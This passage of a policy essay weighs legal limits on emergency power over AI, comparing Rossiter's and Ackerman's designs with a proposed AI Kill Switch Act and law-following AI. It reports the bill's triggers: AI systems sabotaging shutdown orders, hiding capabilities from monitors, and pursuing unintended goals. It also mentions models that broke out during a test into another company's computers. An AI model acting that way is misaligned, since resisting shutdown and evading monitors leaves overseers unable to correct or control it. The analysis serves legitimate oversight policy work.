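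Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts, modeled on two federal nuclear safety bodies with five seats each. A supermajority would have to approve each risky step, such as starting a large training run or letting a new model work inside the project. If that meant two-thirds of a five-member board, four members would have to agree and any two could block. Stopping would be much easier, since the president alone could halt a training run, and so could a junior technician for a short time. By contrast, the panel of scientists that advised on the use of the first atomic bombs could only make recommendations.

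Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety so that a few experts do not become too powerful. The wider government, not the board, would decide how to use the AI against other countries, and in an emergency that would probably mean the president. The board's independence is also uncertain. In December 2025, Rozenshtein expected the Supreme Court to let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. A president with that power could replace any board member who voted no, although the Senate would have to confirm the replacement.

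## Can emergency power over AI be granted with limits that hold?

A safety board can do little to limit a president who can replace its members. Schmitt thought that any legal limit would fail in a true exception, but several American scholars have tried to design emergency powers that a legislature could grant and later take back. They wrote before advanced AI, but a bill now in Congress on emergency power over AI can be judged against their designs.

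### Rossiter's constitutional dictatorship

The political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), studied how Germany, France, Britain and the United States had governed through wars and depressions. He concluded that no government can survive if it "excludes dictatorship when the life of the nation is at stake." By constitutional dictatorship he meant a temporary grant of extraordinary power to save the constitution, much like the early Roman office. He set out eleven criteria for keeping it within bounds. The main ones are:

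- The people who will hold the power should not decide when it begins or when it ends.
- The government should settle how the power will end before anyone uses it.
- The measures should go no further than the crisis requires, and none should be permanent.
- Whoever uses the power should have to answer for it.

The most important rule is that a leader should not judge whether he needs emergency powers, because he will usually find that he does. American practice breaks this rule. *Constitutional Dictatorship* (2010), an article by the law professors Levinson and Balkin that borrows Rossiter's title, describes the usual pattern. The president announces a crisis and asks Congress for new powers. Congress grants them and usually never repeals them, so later presidents can use them in very different situations. Levinson and Balkin add that American emergency power is often spread among agencies,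 such as the Federal Reserve in a financial crisis, each with almost unreviewable power in its own field. An agency with emergency power over AI could end up with the same kind of power.

The main objection to Rossiter's criteria is that he gave nobody the job of enforcing them. Weimar's constitution met some of them on paper, but the president dissolved the Reichstag to get around its power to cancel his decrees. Several of the criteria also assume that the crisis will end, and the threat from hostile AI may not.

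### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after September 11, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman expected that terrorists would strike every few years and that frightened legislators would pass harsher permanent laws each time. He proposed giving the government wide powers for a short period and making those powers steadily harder to keep.

Under his plan, the executive could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority of legislators approved it for another two or three months. A two-month extension after that would need 60% of the votes, the next one 70%, and every later one 80%. The table applies these rules to a 100-seat Senate at full attendance, with a first approval lasting two months.

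| Stage | Senators needed to continue the emergency | Senators who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week | None | None |
| Next two months | 50, plus the vice president | 51 |
| Two months at 60% | 60 | 41 |
| Two months at 70% | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that, at 80% | 80 | 21 |
| For comparison: the National Emergencies Act (NEA) | 34, if the president vetoes the resolution ending it | 67, plus 290 representatives |

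Under Ackerman's plan, 21 senators could end an emergency after about six months, even if the other 79 wanted to continue it. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president can keep one going with the support of only 34 senators. In March 2019 the Senate voted 59 to 41 to end Donald Trump's border wall emergency. The 41 votes against ending it were more than enough to sustain a veto in the Senate, but under Ackerman's rules Trump would have needed a majority to continue the emergency at the first vote.

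Ackerman expected the later votes to affect behavior from the start. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators afraid of looking weak can vote for the emergency at first and against it a few months later. Ackerman's plan would also stop a government from letting an emergency expire and declaring another a few days later, as Egypt's government did from 2017 to 2021. After an emergency lapses, the majority needed for a new one falls only gradually, in the same two-month steps.

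Legislators also need information. Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, and immediate access to all the government's documents. In the United States, the opposition would be the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls Congress. In an AI emergency, these committees would need test results, system logs and staff who could understand them.

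In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) replied that the plan was "broad where it needs to be narrow" and too short where it needed to last. They thought much of the work of preventing terrorism, such as translating and comparing intelligence, was dull and continuous and needed no emergency. The same is true of testing AI models and protecting them from theft. They also warned that having an emergency procedure would create pressure to use it. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that the attack did not count as an emergency.

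Tribe and Gudridge's most damaging criticism is that Ackerman said little about what powers an emergency would give the government. If Congress lists the powers in advance, they may not fit the crisis. Tribe and Gudridge imagined hackers shutting down the power grid of the northeastern states for a month in winter, which would call for different measures from a hunt for a suicide bomber. If Congress waits for the crisis, it has to weigh security against liberty in the first days of panic. For AI, a vote of 60 senators to continue an emergency would reveal little unless the law specified whether they were approving tests of new models or the seizure of a laboratory.

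Tribe and Gudridge also argued that repeated votes might push legislators toward extremes, since groups that already agree tend to become more extreme as they deliberate. By their account, Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, replied that research on this tendency is better suited to juries. They admitted that nobody could know in advance which effect would be stronger. Their deeper worry was that a country that sets its constitution aside for a while and then treats that period as irrelevant loses the lessons of its mistakes, as Americans would have done by forgetting *Korematsu*.

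The plan has another weakness in the United States. Ackerman knew that a constitutional amendment was hopeless, so he suggested an ordinary statute, which Congress and the president could replace with another. A government that could not get 80 Senate votes to extend an emergency might need only 60 to get past a filibuster and make its powers permanent. France did something similar in 2017, when it replaced its state of emergency with a counterterrorism law.

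### Gross's public confession

Oren Gross (2003), another law professor, thought governments in a grave crisis would do whatever seemed necessary, regardless of the law. He worried more that emergency rules would spread into ordinary law. In Israel, for example, officials often used emergency orders to send strikers back to work when nothing was urgent, because it was easier than negotiating.

Gross therefore wanted to keep the rules strict and accept that officials would sometimes break them. In his example, the police hold a suspect who has hidden a bomb in a crowded mall, and they are certain that only torture will reveal where it is. He would keep torture illegal without exception. An officer who used it anyway would have to admit it openly, and the public would then judge. The officer might face dismissal, a lawsuit or prison, or the legislature might pass a law granting immunity. In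 *Chaos and Rules*, Gross expected this uncertainty to make officials hesitate before breaking the law.

Lincoln came close to this in July 1861, when he asked Congress to ratify measures he stopped short of calling legal, though by then Congress could hardly have undone them.

The main objection is that officials seldom confess. Gross himself predicted that the police in his example would deny the torture, call it something milder, or claim that necessity made it legal. American presidents now have less to fear from confessing than when Gross wrote, but also less reason to obey the law. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and presidents can pardon subordinates for federal crimes.

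Limits on emergency power over AI may also fail if a violation is discovered too late. If a president illegally shuts down an AI model, the company and its customers will notice at once and can complain, so the public can punish the president. But a president who secretly and illegally took over the strongest AI system might be much harder to punish by the time anyone found out.

### What is in the AI Kill Switch Act?

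Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 in response to the OpenAI incident. The bill would give shutdown power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto an order.

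Before giving an order, the secretary must determine that at least one of these things has happened outside a structured test:

- An AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, which killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
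- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last two triggers can be met without any deaths or damage. Read literally, the fourth could cover ordinary faults, since AI systems often pursue something slightly different from what their makers wanted.

The bill covers a system if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year, and so could widen the reach of a power the secretary also holds.

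An order could require a company to stop running the system, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down completely. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied, and inspectors could check. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. At that rate, a company earning the minimum $500 million a year from the system would lose that amount in 25 days. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

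A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. That court took more than six months to rule on the Pentagon's label for Anthropic.

The secretary must send Congress a report on each order, but the bill sets no deadline. Orders have no expiry date, and the bill has no sunset clause. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws.

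The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If that fails, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be in a stronger position, because his colleagues have elected him to the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, who will control the chamber.

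### How well would its limits hold?

The bill does badly on most of Rossiter's and Ackerman's tests.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else decides when the power begins (Rossiter) | Fails | The secretary both finds the incident and gives the order |
| Someone else decides when it ends (Rossiter) | Partly passes | A court can strike down an order, but otherwise the secretary decides |
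| The law settles the ending in advance (Rossiter) | Fails | Neither the orders nor the power itself expires |
| Measures go no further than necessary (Rossiter) | Passes on paper | An order must be proportionate to the incident |
| Officials answer for what they did (Rossiter) | Partly passes | Congress gets a report, but with no deadline |
| Legislators must soon approve (Ackerman) | Fails | Congress never votes on an order |
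| The opposition sees the evidence (Ackerman) | Fails | The opposition gets no special access |

Most of these faults would be easy to fix. Orders could expire after two weeks unless a court or Congress extended them, and the report to Congress could be due within days. Neither change would delay the first order.

Even without the bill, the executive can shut a model down for weeks, using a law that Congress did not design for the purpose. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. The controls formally barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Access returned on July 1, the day after the department lifted the controls. In Politico's *House AI 'kill switch'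 bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process." His bill would supply more of both, but it would not stop a future administration from using export law again whenever the new procedure was inconvenient.

The bill might not cover an incident like the one in July. OpenAI's models broke out during a test, and Tom's Hardware points out that the bill's exception for structured testing would seem to apply. A secretary could argue that the test was over once the models were inside another company's computers, but the text does not settle this. Broadband Breakfast adds that the bill is aimed at systems offered to customers, and one of the models had not been released. The bill would therefore do little to control a secret model that a company was using to build its successor.

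### Stopping a system and taking it over

The bill's weak limits would be much more dangerous if it let the government use the AI systems it shut down. Stopping a model gives a president no new ability to spy on opponents or attack another country, and it is fairly easy to reverse because the company keeps the weights and can switch the model back on. But a president who takes over a model gains its capabilities, possibly including the means to resist the courts and legislators who might want it back.

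Time limits also protect people less well against a government takeover of a model than against a shutdown. If the secretary wrongly shuts down a model for a week, customers lose a week's use of it. But a government that controlled a very capable model for a week could use it to break into its rivals' networks or build a surveillance system, and it would keep the results after the order expired.

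Still, an administration could abuse the power to stop AI systems. It could threaten a company that criticized it, or shut down several companies and leave a friendly one in charge of the market, much as the president does in one ending of *AI 2027*. A shutdown could also harm people who rely on the system, such as patients in a hospital that uses it. Many of the people affected would be abroad, and Politico reports that other governments are increasingly wary of Washington's control over the American models they use.

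The bill slightly blurs the line between stopping an AI system and using it. Under the bill, an order "may include" the listed actions, which leaves room for others. A secretary might claim that handing the model to the government was a proportionate response. Courts would probably reject that claim, because every listed action stops or restricts a system, and judges usually read open-ended lists in line with their examples. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that forbids the government to use any system it has shut down.

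This difference is a good reason to treat the two powers separately. A single official might reasonably stop a system for a few days without approval, but taking one over should require a vote of Congress first. Each extension should then need a larger majority, as in Ackerman's proposal.

### Ending emergencies after 30 days

Some members of Congress want to change the National Emergencies Act so that a national emergency ends after 30 days unless both chambers vote to approve it. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, introduced one such bill in March 2019, during the fight over the border wall. A Senate committee approved it that year, but Congress has not passed it or any similar bill since.

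Under the reform, an emergency would end unless a majority in each chamber voted to continue it, whereas now it continues if Congress does nothing. To keep it in force, a president would need 218 representatives and 50 senators plus the vice president, instead of 34 senators.

Pennsylvania tried something similar in May 2021, when its voters limited a governor's emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The governor had repeatedly renewed an emergency over opioid deaths since 2018. It ended in August 2021 when legislators did not extend it, though people in the state were still dying of overdoses. Requiring a vote can therefore end an emergency that a leader would have kept, but it can also end one whose cause remains.

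The reform would limit presidential power over AI less than its supporters might hope. Lee's 2019 bill left out emergencies that rely on IEEPA, to avoid disrupting sanctions. A president can use the Defense Production Act, export controls and the supply chain laws without declaring an emergency, and the same would be true of the kill switch. Among the powers over AI, the 30-day rule would mainly cover the untested one over communications networks. To put time limits on the rest, Congress would have to write them into each statute.

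### AI that refuses unlawful orders

All these limits depend on people who might refuse illegal orders, and AI could replace many of those people. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars have therefore proposed law-following AI, meaning systems that refuse to break important laws even when the person in charge tells them to. Developers would train a system to do this, and testers would give it illegal orders in simulations before the government could use it. Congress could refuse to fund any system that failed.

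Such a system would be most useful when an order was plainly illegal. South Korea's constitution allows martial law to restrict the press and the courts but gives no power to suspend the National Assembly. An AI system controlling the Assembly's gates in December 2024 could have recognized that an order to keep the members out was unlawful and refused it at once, which the police did not do that night.

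Legality is often much less clear. American judges disagreed for months about whether Trump's emergency tariffs were lawful, and customs officers had to collect them in the meantime. An AI system could paralyze the government if it refused every doubtful order, but it would offer little protection if it always accepted the government's view. One compromise is to have it refuse only clear violations and report doubtful orders to an inspector outside the chain of command.

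Law-following AI also offers little protection against bad law. The Reichstag Fire Decree was formally valid, so a system that followed the law as written would have helped arrest Hitler's opponents. A president could also have the system retrained. To prevent that, someone outside the executive would have to approve changes to the system and be able to check which version was running.

### Could tight limits block a response that is needed within hours?

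If an AI system starts attacking hospitals or power stations, officials may have to act before Congress can meet. Most of the limits described here would not stop them, because those limits mainly affect how long the government can use emergency power and hardly affect how soon it can start. Ackerman would let the executive act alone for a week or two, Lee's bill would allow 30 days, and an order under the Kill Switch Act would stay in force while the company appealed.

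The objection is stronger against a rule that Congress must vote before the government takes over a system. Congress needed three days to authorize force after September 11, and an AI attack could do its damage in minutes. But no president could get a seized laboratory working for the government in minutes either. Congress can approve rules in advance for very fast defensive steps, such as cutting an infected computer off from a network. It also needs a plan in case an attack keeps its members from meeting. Ackerman cites as a model the German constitution's provision for a small joint committee to replace both chambers.

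Narrow triggers are more likely to cause a dangerous delay. Ackerman would allow an emergency only after an actual attack, and the Kill Switch Act requires an incident that has already happened. Suppose a company's tests show that a model it has released could help almost anyone shut down a power grid. Nobody has used it that way yet, and the discovery came from a test, so the secretary probably could not order a shutdown. Congress could fix this by also allowing an order that lasts only a few days when there is a credible risk of serious harm.

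The government also has to know that something has gone wrong, and the bill gives a company up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the danger has to be stopped within hours, cutting that deadline to one day would help far more than removing Congress or the courts from the process.
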